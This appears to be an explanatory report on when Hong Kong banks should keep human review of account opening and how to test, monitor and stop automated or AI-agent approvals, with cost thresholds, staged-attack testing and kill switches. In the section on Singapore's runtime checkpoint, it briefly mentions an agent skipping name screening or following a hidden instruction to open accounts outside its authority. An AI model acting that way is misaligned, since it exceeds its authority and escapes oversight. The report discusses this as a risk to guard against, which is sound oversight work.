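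The face-matching experiments don't test these claims, because their designers deliberately excluded such clues. The students in Sydney did not know whether the laptop showed the right photograph, so they had no reason to look nervous. Weatherford and colleagues removed the cards' security features or made those features identical, so their results don't show how well people recognise forged cards.

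Software may also be catching up. An AI agent can search the news for an employer, and it doesn't get tired. A reviewer's advantage therefore depends partly on what the bank lets her do. If she sees only the file the software has already read, she can't use outside facts. If the bank divides a gang's 20 applications among 10 reviewers, each will see about two, so they may all miss the shared room.

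A well-equipped reviewer can probably catch some bad customers whom software would accept, but there is much less reason to assume that a particular bank's reviewers do so unless the bank has measured it.

### What makes a review real

A bank that keeps human sign-off should give reviewers enough time to investigate. More time to compare faces helps only a little. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, before participants saw the system's answer, they were about 63% accurate when the faces stayed on screen for 2 seconds and 68% accurate when they stayed for 10. A reviewer with 20 seconds per file can compare the faces, which software does better, but doesn't have time to make a phone call.

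The reviewer must also be able to refuse an application. This follows from the meaning of sign-off more than from any experiment. If she needs her manager's permission to reject an application but not to approve one, or if her bonus depends on the number of accounts opened, she will learn to approve. She should also be able to delay an account while she asks for another document, since many doubtful cases are better resolved with more information than with a refusal.

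The bank should record the reviewer's answer before showing her the machine's. People who see the machine's answer tend to change their own when they shouldn't, so the bank should also keep her first answer and send any disagreement to a second person, who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. This preserves two independent judgments but creates more work. If reviewers doubt 6% of genuine customers, as the passport officers did, 6,000 out of every 100,000 genuine customers will need a second look.

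A bank can test how often reviewers catch forgeries by adding realistic fakes to their queue. If they catch 30 out of 50, the true rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. The bank should use forgeries that have already passed its software, because sign-off is supposed to stop those. The fakes also have to be rare and hard to distinguish from ordinary files, or reviewers will be more alert during the test than usual. Since bursts of fakes have not eliminated the low-prevalence effect, planted cases are better for measuring reviewers than for training them.

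The bank should measure how often reviewers override the software and how often they are right to do so. A reviewer who never disagrees may be working with excellent software or may not be reading the files, and the bank can find out which only by using the planted cases. Reviewers who often disagree may be refusing honest customers. For example, if they reject 100 applications that the software would have approved, later checks may show that they stopped three bad accounts and refused 97 honest customers.

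## Deciding which applications go to a person

A bank that has measured how often its reviewers catch bad applications can work out which applications are worth reviewing. It should first send reviewers the applications that the law requires a person to check, then those its software cannot judge, and compare costs only for the rest. The order matters because a low fraud score does not excuse the bank from a legal duty, and the score is unreliable if the software has misread the identity card.

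### Applications to set aside before using a score

Applications that legally require senior management's approval should go straight to a manager who can give it. An application with a name alert should wait until the alert is resolved, since the bank doesn't yet know whether it needs a manager's approval. If an AI agent approves the accounts, the HKMA's circular on generative AI suggests sending every application to a person during the early stage.

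Other applications need a person because the software has a poor basis for its score:

| What the system finds | Why the score is unreliable | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A type of document it has rarely processed | The software had few examples to learn from | Ask for a chip passport or a branch visit |
| Conflicting evidence or a missing result | At least one fact behind the score may be wrong | Find out which one |
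| Several failed attempts | Each retry gives an impostor another chance | Look at all the attempts together |
| Signs of coercion or vulnerability | The identity may be genuine, but someone else may control the account | Call the applicant in private |
| A phone, address or background that other applications share | The score covers only one application | Examine the whole group |

Guda and colleagues propose a workflow for financial agents that handles missing evidence well. After the agents reach a decision, separate software rebuilds the record of the case. If evidence is missing or a control has failed, the case goes to a person, even if the agents approved the applicant. The same safeguard would work with a simple approval rule in place of the agents.

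The bank should limit retries of the liveness check. Suppose a fake has a 2% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent. An impostor then has about a 6% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and about 18% in ten. The bank should count attempts by both phone and identity card number, because otherwise the impostor could reset the count by reinstalling the app.

When a document looks doubtful, the bank should seek better evidence as well as a second opinion. In June 2026, staff at an HSBC branch in Mong Kok suspected irregularities in the documents that two men had presented to open an account, and police arrested both, according to The Standard's *Two mainlanders arrested in Mong Kok for allegedly using false documents*. The staff had the documents in front of them, though one case doesn't show how many forgeries branch staff miss.

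Coerced applications are harder to refer to a person because the software must first detect a sign of coercion. One sign might be a second voice supplying the answers. Software may miss many others, so the bank should also send a small random sample of apparently clear applications to a person and give every applicant a way to ask for help.

Applications can share details for innocent reasons. Two from one phone may come from a married couple, while twelve are more likely to come from a gang. One reviewer should see all the linked applications, and the bank should open none of the accounts until she has finished.

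### A threshold for the rest

The remaining applicants have passed the required checks, so the bank may approve them without human sign-off. Human review makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes. That comparison depends on six quantities, shown below with hypothetical values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the application is fraudulent | Differs by applicant |
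| *L* | Loss if a fraudulent account opens | HK$60,000 |
| *c* | Cost of one review | HK$80 |
| *m* | Share of fraudulent applications that the reviewer misses | 0.3 |
| *r* | Share of good customers whom the reviewer wrongly refuses | 0.01 |
| *V* | Harm of refusing a good customer | HK$2,000 |

If the system approves the application automatically, the expected cost is *pL*. If a person reviews it, the bank always pays *c*. It also loses *L* if she misses a fraudster and causes harm *V* if she refuses a good customer, so the expected cost is

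*c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*rV*

Automatic approval therefore costs less when

*pL*(1 − *m*) < *c* + (1 − *p*)*rV*

The left side is the loss that the reviewer would prevent, and the right side is the cost of using her. The two are equal when *p* reaches the threshold

*p*₀ = (*c* + *rV*) / (*L*(1 − *m*) + *rV*)

With the illustrative values, this is 100 / 42,020, or about 0.24%. The system should approve applicants whose chance of being a fraudster is below about 1 in 420, and refer the rest to a person.

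Changing one value at a time shows which assumptions matter:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| Reviewers miss half of the frauds | 0.33% |
| Reviewers miss 90% of the frauds | 1.7% |
| Reviewers refuse 6% of good customers | 0.47% |
| The loss is HK$200,000 | 0.07% |
| The loss is HK$5,000 | 2.8% |

In the earlier example, 90,000 genuine customers and 11 people with forged cards passed the software. The average *p* among them is about 0.012%, a twentieth of the threshold. Reviewing one of these files would cost about HK$100 and prevent about HK$5 of loss.

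That example leaves out mules, and *m* may be different for them. A reviewer who asks for better documents might expose most forgers but few mules. The bank should therefore estimate *p*, *L* and *m* separately for each kind of fraud and add up the losses that a review would prevent.

### Where the rule fails

The bank should include scam victims' losses in *L*, even if it would never have to pay them, because much of the loss from a bad account falls on victims outside the bank. The 2025 police totals in The Standard's *HKAB launches Anti-Fraud Education Campaign after $8 billion lost last year* average about HK$200,000 a case. If the bank counted only its own costs, say HK$3,000 in write-offs and staff time, the threshold would rise to 4.7%. The system would then approve someone with a 4% chance of being a fraudster, and victims would bear most of the expected loss.

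*L* is hard to estimate because one fraud can use several accounts and one account can serve several frauds. In the October 2025 police case, 18 mule accounts handled more than HK$10 million each on average. If *L* were close to that, the rule would send almost every applicant to a reviewer, provided reviewers could recognise mules. But the amount laundered isn't the same as the harm done, and a gang that one bank refuses may open an account at another.

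The estimate of *p* is least reliable for new attacks, because the model learned from old ones. The HKMA expects new types of scams to keep emerging, according to The Standard's *HKMA says it receives 18 reports on cybersecurity incidents this year*. Suppose the model estimates *p* at 0.1% for applications that use a new forgery, but the true value is 0.5%. The system would approve them, although a review would have saved about HK$110 on each.

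The rule also treats the risk of each application as independent, but a forgery that works once may work hundreds of times. A sudden rise in similar applications is therefore a reason to refer them to a person, even if every score is below the threshold.

Finally, the bank can't use the rule to avoid a legal duty. It has to screen a name even if screening costs more than the loss it prevents. And if the bank has actual grounds for suspicion, it must consider whether to report them rather than accept them as a 0.2% risk.

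### Models that abstain when unsure

Computer scientists call this kind of routing selective prediction. A model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. The idea goes back to a rule Chow published in 1970. *READY or Not* (2026) applies it to business AI agents that either accept a result or pass it to a person.

Coverage is the share of applications the system decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those applications. If a bank's system decides 80,000 of 100,000 applications and gets eight wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 0.01%. A supplier that quotes only a low error rate may have achieved it by referring every difficult application to a person.

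*GLiDE* (2026), which describes a decision model trained with the help of reasoning models, distinguishes two ways of abstaining. In deferral, the user sets a confidence threshold outside the model and can change it at any time. In explicit abstention, the model learns during training to answer "I don't know". A bank can use both, but it needs deferral because the threshold should change whenever account limits or review costs change.

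The routing rule also needs calibrated probabilities. Of the applications that the model scores at 0.2%, about two in 1,000 should turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank applicants perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose a supplier trained its model on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine applications, but only 0.2% of the bank's applicants are fraudulent. If the two sets of applicants otherwise look alike, an applicant scored at 10% has only about a 0.02% chance of being fraudulent. Without a correction, the bank would refer many applicants whom it should have approved.

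Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 applications that the model scores at 0.24%, the bank should expect 24 frauds, though any number from about 15 to 34 would be unsurprising. Among 1,000, it should expect two or three, but it would find none about one time in 11 even if the model were right. Some frauds are discovered months later or never, so the bank should not treat few detected frauds in the first quarter as proof that its scores are accurate.

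A system can also meet an overall accuracy guarantee while failing on rare cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, here 90% of the time. If the set for an applicant contains only "genuine", the system can approve the application. If it contains both "genuine" and "fraudulent", or neither, the file goes to a person.

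Singh and colleagues used 15 public datasets in which one outcome was less common, including card fraud, loan defaults and failing truck parts. The standard method can meet its 90% target overall by doing well on the common outcome. For the rarer outcome, its prediction sets contained the right answer only 30.5% of the time. Setting a separate standard for each outcome raised this to 92.2%, but the share of cases that needed a person rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. A bank that buys a "90% guarantee" should therefore ask whether it still holds when fraudulent applications are measured separately.

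Singh and colleagues found that when missing a rare case cost ten times as much as a false alarm, referring cases to people saved money only if the reviewers got fewer than 18% of those cases wrong. That limit won't transfer directly to a bank, because the study used the same human error rate for missed cases and false alarms, and none of its datasets covered account opening.

A bank may be able to get better at choosing which applications go to a person without replacing its fraud model. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) trained a predictor on all the data and then separately estimated how wrong it was likely to be on each case. Better estimates led to better decisions about when to use a human expert, for both weak and strong predictors. The paper tested predictions of quantities, not fraud detection, but a bank could try the same approach by calibrating a supplier's scores on its own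 applicants.

An AI agent may write "95% certain" without any record of being right 95% of the time, so banks need to be careful when using its stated confidence. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses agreement between several predictors as a sign of confidence. In account opening, this method could catch occasional errors, but a good forgery may lead all the predictors to the same wrong answer.

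### Opening with low limits

A bank can reduce *L* as well as estimate *p*. The HKMA encouraged this for business customers in *Introduction of Tiered Account Services* (2019). A "Simple Bank Account" offers fewer services than an ordinary one, so the bank can do less extensive checks. If the customer later wants more services, the bank does any further checks that the added risk requires. The AMLO still applies in full from the start.

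The HKMA now recommends tiered accounts for individuals too. With the illustrative figures, cutting the possible loss from HK$60,000 to HK$5,000 raises the threshold from 0.24% to 2.8%. The system could then open a limited account for an applicant with a 1% chance of being a fraudster, instead of making them wait for a reviewer.

The bank needs a cap on the total amount that can leave the account before its next check. A daily limit of HK$5,000 is not enough, because a criminal could move HK$50,000 in ten days. If a victim pays in more than the total cap, the bank can still freeze the rest and perhaps return it. Even with a total cap of HK$5,000 per account, a gang with 40 accounts could move HK$200,000, so the bank still has to look for links between applications.

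Raising the limits is a second approval, and the bank needs to route it separately because it brings *L* back up to HK$60,000 and the threshold back down to 0.24%. If three months of ordinary salary payments and spending have reduced the customer's *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the system can raise the limits. If *p* is still 1%, a person should decide. The bank should not raise limits just because time has passed, since a criminal can leave the account unused for three months.

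Low limits also inconvenience honest customers. Someone who can't pay her rent from a new account may not consider it open, so the bank should explain the limits before she applies and tell her how to raise them.

### Four designs for the same applicants

Suppose 100,000 applicants remain after the bank sets aside the cases that need a person anyway. The model gives 95,000 of them low scores, and 20 of these are fraudsters. The other 5,000 have higher scores and include 80 fraudsters. The average *p* is about 0.02% in the large group and 1.6% in the small one, so the rule would approve the large group and refer the small one.

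The bank could use one of four designs: full human sign-off, automatic approval with referral, opening with low limits and reviewing later, or full autonomy. The table includes two versions of each of the last two designs.

| Design | Reviews | Fraudsters who get a full account | Good customers who end up without an account | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sign-off | 100,000 | 30 | 999 | HK$11.8 million |
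| Approval with referral of the small group | 5,000 | 44 | 49 | HK$3.1 million |
| Low limits for everyone, later review of all | 100,000 | 30 | 999 | HK$12.1 million |
| Low limits and later review for the small group only | 5,000 | 44 | 49 | HK$3.4 million |
| Full autonomy, approving everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | HK$6.0 million |
| Full autonomy, refusing the small group | 0 | 20 | 4,920 | HK$11.0 million |

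Approval with referral costs the least on these assumptions. Full sign-off stops 14 more fraudsters, but it requires reviewing another 95,000 files and refuses about 950 more good customers. It would be cheaper only if each bad account did at least about HK$680,000 of harm, which is more than the average fraud case but less than the most heavily used mule accounts handle.

The bank could also spend more time on the 5,000 files it refers. If a HK$400 review with a phone call cut the reviewers' miss rate to 10%, 28 fraudsters would get a full account, slightly fewer than under full sign-off. The total cost would be HK$3.8 million. The bank would have to test whether a phone call helps that much.

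Opening accounts with low limits and reviewing them afterwards costs slightly more than reviewing first, because a fraudster can take up to HK$5,000 before the reviewer stops him, but nobody has to wait for an account. Some good customers will lose an account they have already started using, which may hurt them more than a refusal would have.

Under full autonomy, the system must either approve all 5,000 doubtful applicants, including 80 fraudsters, or reject them all, including 4,920 good customers. The table also leaves out correlated failure, which matters most when nobody sees any application before the account opens.

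### Refusing an applicant automatically

Automatic refusal needs a separate threshold, because the harm falls on a different person. Refusing everyone with a given score costs (1 − *p*)*V*, and this is less than the cost of a review when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*V* < *c* + *pmL*

With the same illustrative figures, automatic refusal becomes cheaper when *p* is above 9.5%. At that score, the bank would turn away more than nine honest people for every fraudster. The threshold also depends heavily on *V*. A value of HK$2,000 might be reasonable for someone with two other bank accounts, but not for a new arrival who can't receive wages without an account. If *V* is HK$20,000, the threshold rises to 52%.

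The bank usually doesn't know *V* for a particular applicant, so it should not automatically refuse anyone because of a fraud score. It can automatically refuse an applicant because of a simple fact that a reviewer couldn't change, such as the applicant being under the minimum age, if it explains the reason and how to correct a mistake. A suspicious application should go to a person, who can also consider whether the bank has to report it.

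Automatic refusal can easily turn caution about one product into the exclusion of a whole group. The HKMA told banks in 2023 not to rule out customers merely because they share a background such as nationality. In May 2026 it required additional controls for mainland clients opening new investment accounts. According to Caixin Global's *Hong Kong tightens scrutiny of mainland Chinese investment accounts* (2026), one bank then stopped opening investment accounts for people who held only mainland identification. Yiu (2026) reported in *Mainlanders can still open bank accounts in Hong Kong despite new rules* that some mainland applicants had been rejected. A routing system should apply the extra controls to investment accounts and assess savings account applications separately. If it refused every mainland document, it would exclude thousands of people before anyone at the bank noticed.

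Singapore's financial regulator addressed the same danger in guidelines published in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reported that the regulator wants greater attention to AI that may unfairly deny people financial services, and that it gave lending and insurance as examples. The guidelines don't bind banks in Hong Kong, but wrongly refusing someone an account can cause the same kind of harm.

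An app can also effectively refuse an applicant by requesting new selfies until she gives up. She gets no reasons and may not know that she can ask for a review. The bank should count these abandoned applications as refusals and offer applicants help from a staff member after a few failed attempts. The HKMA has its own hotline and email address for enquiries and feedback about account opening, but an applicant who blames her phone camera is unlikely to use them.

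### Six applicants

The scores below are invented, and the thresholds are the illustrative 0.24% for a full account and 2.8% for a limited one.

| Applicant | What determines the route | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Wong, an accountant verified through iAM Smart | *p* = 0.02% and no warning signs | System | A full account opens at once |
| A student with a photographed identity card and little financial history | *p* = 1% | System, then a reviewer if *p* remains above 0.24% | A limited account opens, and the bank reassesses him before raising the limits |
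| The daughter of a serving senior official in Beijing | The law, whatever her score | Senior management | The account waits for approval and for checks on the source of her wealth and funds |
| A retired man whose answers come from a second voice | Possible coercion | Trained reviewer | She calls him in private before deciding |
| A woman whose phone appears in 11 other applications | Links between applications | One fraud investigator for the whole group | All 12 applications wait, and the investigator refers any suspicion to the money laundering reporting officer |
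| A boy of 16 applying for an account with a minimum age of 18 | A fixed rule | System | The app refuses him, gives the reason and tells him how to correct a wrong date of birth |

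## Testing readiness and keeping control after launch

The thresholds for referring an application to a person depend on how many frauds the software misses and how much each one costs. A bank has to measure both before it lets software open accounts alone, and afterwards it has to notice when the figures go out of date. It can do this in four stages, each with a slightly larger possible loss.

Hong Kong's banks introduced remote account opening in much the same way. In its 2020 review, which still applies, the HKMA found that every bank it examined had assessed the money-laundering risks before launch, and that their financial crime compliance teams had approved the assessments. The banks then started small and expanded as they gained experience. In the covering letter, *Feedback from recent thematic reviews of Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Financing of Terrorism* (2020), the HKMA told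 banks to consider the size and complexity of their customer groups and services when deciding which practices to adopt.

| Stage | Main measure | Pass mark and reason | Who signs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on past cases | Share of staged attacks that pass | Low enough to keep losses within the bank's limit | Head of financial crime compliance |
| Silent run beside human decisions | Errors among cases where the system and reviewers disagree | No automatic approval of anyone who legally needs senior management's approval, because the bank cannot waive the law | Heads of compliance and account opening |
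| Low-limit accounts only | Fraud and losses among accounts of the same age | No worse than accounts that people approved | Senior management |
| Wider use | The same measures, with new staged attacks every month | The stricter attack limit for full accounts, because each mistake costs more | Senior management, which renews its approval every year |

The manager responsible for automatic approvals should request each move, and compliance should be able to refuse it. Internal auditors should examine the evidence but not sign off on the move, because if they did, they would have to audit their own decision.

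### Testing on past cases

The first test runs the system on old applications. How often the system agrees with the bank's staff is a weak standard because the staff made mistakes too.

Suppose the bank tests 10,000 past applications, 50 of them with forged cards. Its reviewers caught 25 of the forgeries and wrongly refused 600 genuine customers. Three imaginary systems would score as follows:

| System | Forgeries accepted | Genuine customers refused | Agreement with reviewers |
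|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every human decision | 25 | 600 | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 93.75% |
| Approves everyone | 50 | 0 | 93.75% |

The perfect system gets the same score as one that approves everyone, and both lose to the system that repeats every human mistake.

The bank should instead test the system on cases where later evidence has shown the right answer, such as accounts that investigators confirmed as fraudulent and accounts with several years of ordinary use. Refused applicants have no account history to check, so the bank should investigate a sample of them again. It should also test on more recent applications than the ones it used to set the thresholds. Otherwise, it learns only how well the system handles the kinds of fraud in the earlier data.

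The test should include politically exposed persons whose names have several spellings. If the system approves even one who needs senior management's approval, that is a legal failure, and the bank should find the cause before moving on, even if the system's average results are good.

Some banks in the HKMA's review wrote their own test cases, using research and intelligence about criminals' methods. Others worked closely with their suppliers and could explain which features of an identity card the software compared. Banks that knew less about the technology had more trouble introducing it and ran a greater risk of results that nobody could explain. A bank that knows which features the software checks can also ask testers to forge a card that gets those features right.

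### How many attacks to stage

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks pass, a bank needs 2,995 attacks without a success, by the same calculation as for HSBC's 20 deepfakes. If 0.5% of applications are attacks, it would have to wait for

2,995 / 0.005 = 599,000 applications

A bank with 100,000 applicants a year would wait about six years, and the software and the fakes would have changed by then. It also wouldn't know how many attacks had succeeded, because a successful impostor looks like an ordinary customer. The bank therefore needs independent testers to stage the attacks.

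The pass mark should come from the loss the bank is willing to bear:

highest acceptable share = tolerated loss per year / (attacks per year × loss per account)

Suppose a bank expects 500 attacks a year, loses HK$60,000 on each full account opened with a faked identity, and tolerates HK$30,000 a year in such losses. It can let 0.1% of attacks pass. If low limits cut the loss to HK$5,000 per account, the acceptable share rises to 1.2%, and 249 test attacks without a success are enough to show that the system meets it. The bank can therefore launch low-limit accounts first, because they require about a twelfth as many test attacks.

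HK$30,000 is a strict limit, equal to one bad full account every two years. A bank that tolerated HK$300,000 could let 1% of attacks pass, and its system would need to stop 299 test attacks in a row. Even the best document checker in the 2025 US tests, which accepted 0.88% of forgeries and so meets the 1% limit, would stop 299 in a row only about 7% of the time.

A larger test can allow a few failures. One successful attack in about 4,740, or two in about 6,300, still shows a rate below 1 in 1,000. The bank has to fix the number of attacks in advance, because testers who can stop whenever the results look good will make the system seem safer than it is. The best US document checker would fail any of these larger tests, since it would accept about 26 of 2,995 forgeries. To meet the 1-in-1,000 limit, a bank will probably need to read the chip in the identity card.

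The attacks must also differ from one another. If testers submit the same fake 2,995 times, they learn almost nothing about other fakes. If they divide the attacks evenly among ten kinds and none succeeds, the bank can be confident that the success rate for each kind is below about 1%. The bank should judge the system by its result on the kind of attack it handles worst.

Possessing a forged identity card is a crime in Hong Kong, so the bank should agree the test with the police before staging attacks. Banks that use the same supplier could share the cost of a test, although each would still have to test its own app and settings.

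### The silent run

In a silent run, the system decides on every live application, but its decisions have no effect. Reviewers continue to approve accounts without seeing the system's decisions. Live applications include blurred photographs and abandoned attempts that may be missing from the bank's archive. The run should last several weeks and cover nights and weekends, when the system would later work alone.

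The most useful cases are those where the system and the reviewers disagree. Suppose that, in 20,000 applications, the system would have approved 700 people whom the reviewers refused. A senior reviewer examines these files without knowing which answer came from the software, and finds good grounds for refusal in 40. The bank has to fix whatever caused the system to miss those 40. It also learns that its reviewers turned away 660 people without good reason. The senior reviewer should also check a random sample of cases where the system and the reviewers agreed, since a good forgery can fool both.

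A silent run provides little evidence about attacks. If 0.5% of applications were attacks, a run of 20,000 would include about 100. Even if the bank could identify them all and the system had stopped every one, the true share of attacks that get through could still be as high as 3%. Testers should therefore send some staged attacks through the live app, which also tests the customer's phone and the connection to the supplier.

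The bank should also make parts of the system fail on purpose. For example, if the bank disconnects the liveness check, the system should refer the next application to a person. If the system approves the application anyway, the bank has found a serious fault without opening a bad account.

This stage is a good time to talk to the HKMA. The HKMA (2026) expects the larger banks to keep reviewing their plans for using AI against financial crime and to report new uses when asked. Some banks in the 2020 review got early feedback through the HKMA's sandbox and its Fintech Supervisory Chatroom, where banks can discuss new technology with the regulator. If an AI agent makes the approvals, the bank should expect to stay at this stage longer, because the HKMA wants a person to keep control of the decision during early use of generative AI.

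### Opening low-limit accounts

At the third stage, the system opens accounts without a person reviewing the application first. The bank should begin with standard-risk customers, cap the number of accounts the system can open each day, and limit the total amount that can leave each account.

Staff should check every application soon after the account opens, as banks generally did when they first introduced remote opening. According to the HKMA's review, those checks measured how often the technology wrongly accepted or rejected people, and looked for new methods people were using to deceive it. The banks planned to check fewer applications over time, depending on how reliable and consistent the technology was, what other safeguards they had, and what the HKMA told them. A low number of errors in the first month would not be enough by itself to justify checking fewer applications.

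These checks can expose a forged card within days but rarely expose a mule. The HKMA observed that money-laundering risks often appear only when the customer uses the account. A mule may wait before selling the account, a victim may not report the fraud immediately, and the police then have to trace the payments.

The bank should always compare automatic and human approvals of the same age, because mule accounts take time to find. Suppose two equally large groups of accounts, one approved automatically and the other by staff, each contain 40 mules, and the bank finds 10 of the 40 within three months and 36 within a year. If it compares three-month-old automatic approvals with year-old human approvals, automatic approval will look much safer even though both groups contain the same number of mules.

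The bank can also test whether human sign-off helps. In the earlier example, 80 of the 5,000 applicants with higher fraud scores were fraudsters. The bank could randomly choose half of this group for human review and give the other half low-limit accounts immediately. Each half should contain about 40 fraudsters. If reviewers miss 30% of them, about 12 will get accounts in the reviewed half, compared with about 40 in the other. That difference is large enough to detect even if the bank doesn't discover every fraud.

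The same experiment would not work for the 95,000 applicants with low scores, because only 20 of them were fraudsters. Reviewing a random 10% of the group would cover about two of those 20. For this group, the bank has to rely mainly on staged attacks.

Some banks in the HKMA's review held a separate post-implementation review 6 to 12 months after launch. A bank concerned about mules should wait the full year if it can, because in the example above it would know about only 60% of them after six months.

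### Checking accounts that nobody reviewed

Once the bank allows wider use, it can limit the checks after opening to a random sample of accounts. Reviewers should see these files in the same queue as referred applications and planted forgeries, without knowing which is which. If they know the software has already approved a file, they will tend to agree with the decision.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends tracking how often reviewers override an AI agent and how long they take. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. Very few overrides or very short reviews may mean that people are approving without thinking. Good software would also lead to few overrides, so the bank needs the planted forgeries to tell whether reviewers are paying attention.

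A random sample finds common mistakes much better than rare frauds. Suppose the system approves the 95,000 low-score applicants, including the 20 fraudsters, and reviewers check a random 2,000 of those files. The sample has only about a one-in-three chance of including any fraudster, and the reviewer could miss the fraud. But if the system has failed to store a required check in 2% of files, the sample will contain about 40 such files. The bank should therefore use blind review to find faulty processes, and continue to stage attacks to find out whether fakes get through.

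As well as the random sample, the bank can check a second sample of applications that look unusual, such as those from a new model of phone. It should report the two sets of results separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate for all automatic approvals.

**Clusters of applications.** The bank has to decide how many linked applications should raise an alert. If two people a day apply from one housing estate on average, and their applications are independent, nine or more will arrive on about one day in 4,200. A bank that watches 5,000 such groups would get about one false alarm a day at that threshold. An alert should therefore pause only the linked applications until an investigator looks at them, while other customers continue as usual.

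The bank can compare a customer's first transactions with what she told it. If Ms Wong said she would receive a salary, but 15 strangers pay her in her first week and the money leaves within minutes, the bank has good reason to investigate. Some banks in the HKMA's review planned special monitoring rules for customers who had joined remotely. Others used or were exploring data they had collected to prevent fraud.

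The review also found that some banks had set up working groups drawn from their anti-fraud and financial crime compliance teams. In some cases, the two teams met regularly to study trends and investigate frauds together. A bank with automatic approval should include the staff who run it in these meetings. When investigators confirm that an account belongs to a mule, they should send the original application back to those staff, who can look for other accounts the system approved on similar evidence.

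### New frauds and new software

The HKMA wants banks to keep recalibrating their remote systems as criminals change their methods. When the police warn of a new way to alter identity cards, for example, a bank should have testers alter cards that way within days and submit them to the system. If the system accepts any, the bank should refer all applications that the method could affect to staff, fix the fault, and recheck accounts already opened. If the fix raises a threshold, the bank has to repeat its earlier tests before returning to automatic approval.

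A supplier can also change the system when the fraud hasn't changed, for example by issuing a face matcher with a different score scale. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of every update and to let the bank keep the old version while it tests the new one. The bank can run both versions on the same applications for a few weeks, use only the old one to make decisions, and investigate the cases where their results differ.

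IMDA warns that a change to one AI agent can affect others that depend on it. It recommends deciding in advance which changes require a review. These should include changes to the model, instructions and source documents. In an IMDA case study, the company Cyber Sierra developed an agent to answer security questionnaires. The agent was later used at a large financial institution in Hong Kong. During early development, it gave wrong answers when it found several versions of a document, some of which had expired. The developers solved this by labelling the documents with their dates and versions, so that fixed rules selected the current one. Telling the agent to be careful would have been less reliable. The same method could prevent an account-opening agent from applying an outdated acceptance policy.

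Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), also sets expectations for testing, monitoring and change management in its October 2026 guidelines on AI risk. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reported that a financial institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A bank can realistically do this only if it has another way to open accounts. MAS has given institutions until October 2028 to meet the expectations on controls.

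### A checkpoint and a record

In July 2026, MAS published a more specific proposal called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with financial institutions and technology companies. SAFR places a checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its action. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the agent must declare each action, and the system must authorise and assess it before the agent acts. SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what MAS may require later.

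Applied to Ms Wong, it could work like this:

1. The agent declares that it wants to open a full account for her.
2. Separate software confirms that the agent has authority to open full accounts for standard-risk Hong Kong residents.
3. The software checks that her file contains every required result, that her scores meet the thresholds, and that the system hasn't reached its daily cap.
4. It records the result, then opens the account, blocks it or refers the application to a person.

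SAFR's checkpoint would stop an agent that had skipped the name screening or followed a hidden instruction to open an account outside its authority. The bank still has to test whether the evidence is genuine, because an impostor whose forged card had passed the document check would have a file that appeared complete, and the checkpoint would let it through.

SAFR covers agents that act without waiting for a person, including those that approve credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* lists trials in payments, treasury work, wealth management, compliance review and drafting client materials. None of these trials tested retail account opening, though reviewing documents for compliance comes closest.

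A bank should keep a similar record even if it uses a simple rule instead of an agent. The record for each account should include the evidence the system received, every score and failed attempt, the software and policy versions, the thresholds at the time, and the limits on the account. If the bank uses a language model, it should also keep the exact output, because the model may answer differently if run again. More than half of financial institutions in the HKIMR survey of Hong Kong's financial sector considered explainability and operational risk the main challenges of AI agents, according to HK01.

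The bank can test its records by asking someone outside the team to choose 20 accounts at random and explain why the system opened each one. If that person has to ask the supplier which version was running, the records are incomplete.

### Stopping automatic approval

The bank needs a way to stop automatic approval so that customers can still apply in the app but staff review every application. The bank should also be able to stop one route at a time. If a new forgery defeats the check on photographed cards, for example, applicants who use iAM Smart could still get accounts automatically.

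The bank should decide in advance which events will halt AI approvals. Otherwise, managers may spend hours arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough. Clear triggers include a staged attack that gets past the system after being blocked in earlier tests, an unapproved supplier update, and a failure of the software that monitors new accounts. Any one of several trained managers should be able to stop approvals, but restarting them should require two people, one of them from compliance.

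The bank needs to be able to stop automatic approvals quickly. A system that approves 95,000 accounts a year opens about 260 a day, so if nobody can reach a manager for eight hours on a Sunday, it will open nearly 90 more. The bank should practise the stop outside office hours and measure the time between the alarm and the last automatic approval. After a stop, it has to find the accounts the system had already opened on similar evidence and restrict any that look suspicious.

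IMDA recommends that an agent's action not go ahead when human supervisors are unreachable. For account opening, this means a referred application waits until someone is available. The wait may annoy the customer, but the bank shouldn't approve an application just because the queue is long.

It is harder to have enough people to take the work back. Suppose the bank normally refers 5,000 of its 100,000 yearly applications to human reviewers, or about 14 a day. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, one reviewer can handle 42 in a seven-hour day, so one person on duty is enough. If the bank stops AI approvals, people must review about 274 applications a day, which requires seven reviewers on duty. To cover seven days a week, the bank needs about 10 trained people, before allowing for holidays and illness. With only the usual reviewer, a two-week stop would leave a backlog of more than 3,200 applications.

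Branch staff could provide this reserve, but only if they keep practising. IMDA warns that people can lose their skills when agents do the work, which makes it harder to continue without the agents. The reserve reviewers could each spend a day a month checking real applications with planted forgeries among them. A bank that expects to save the entire cost of its reviewers has probably left out this expense.

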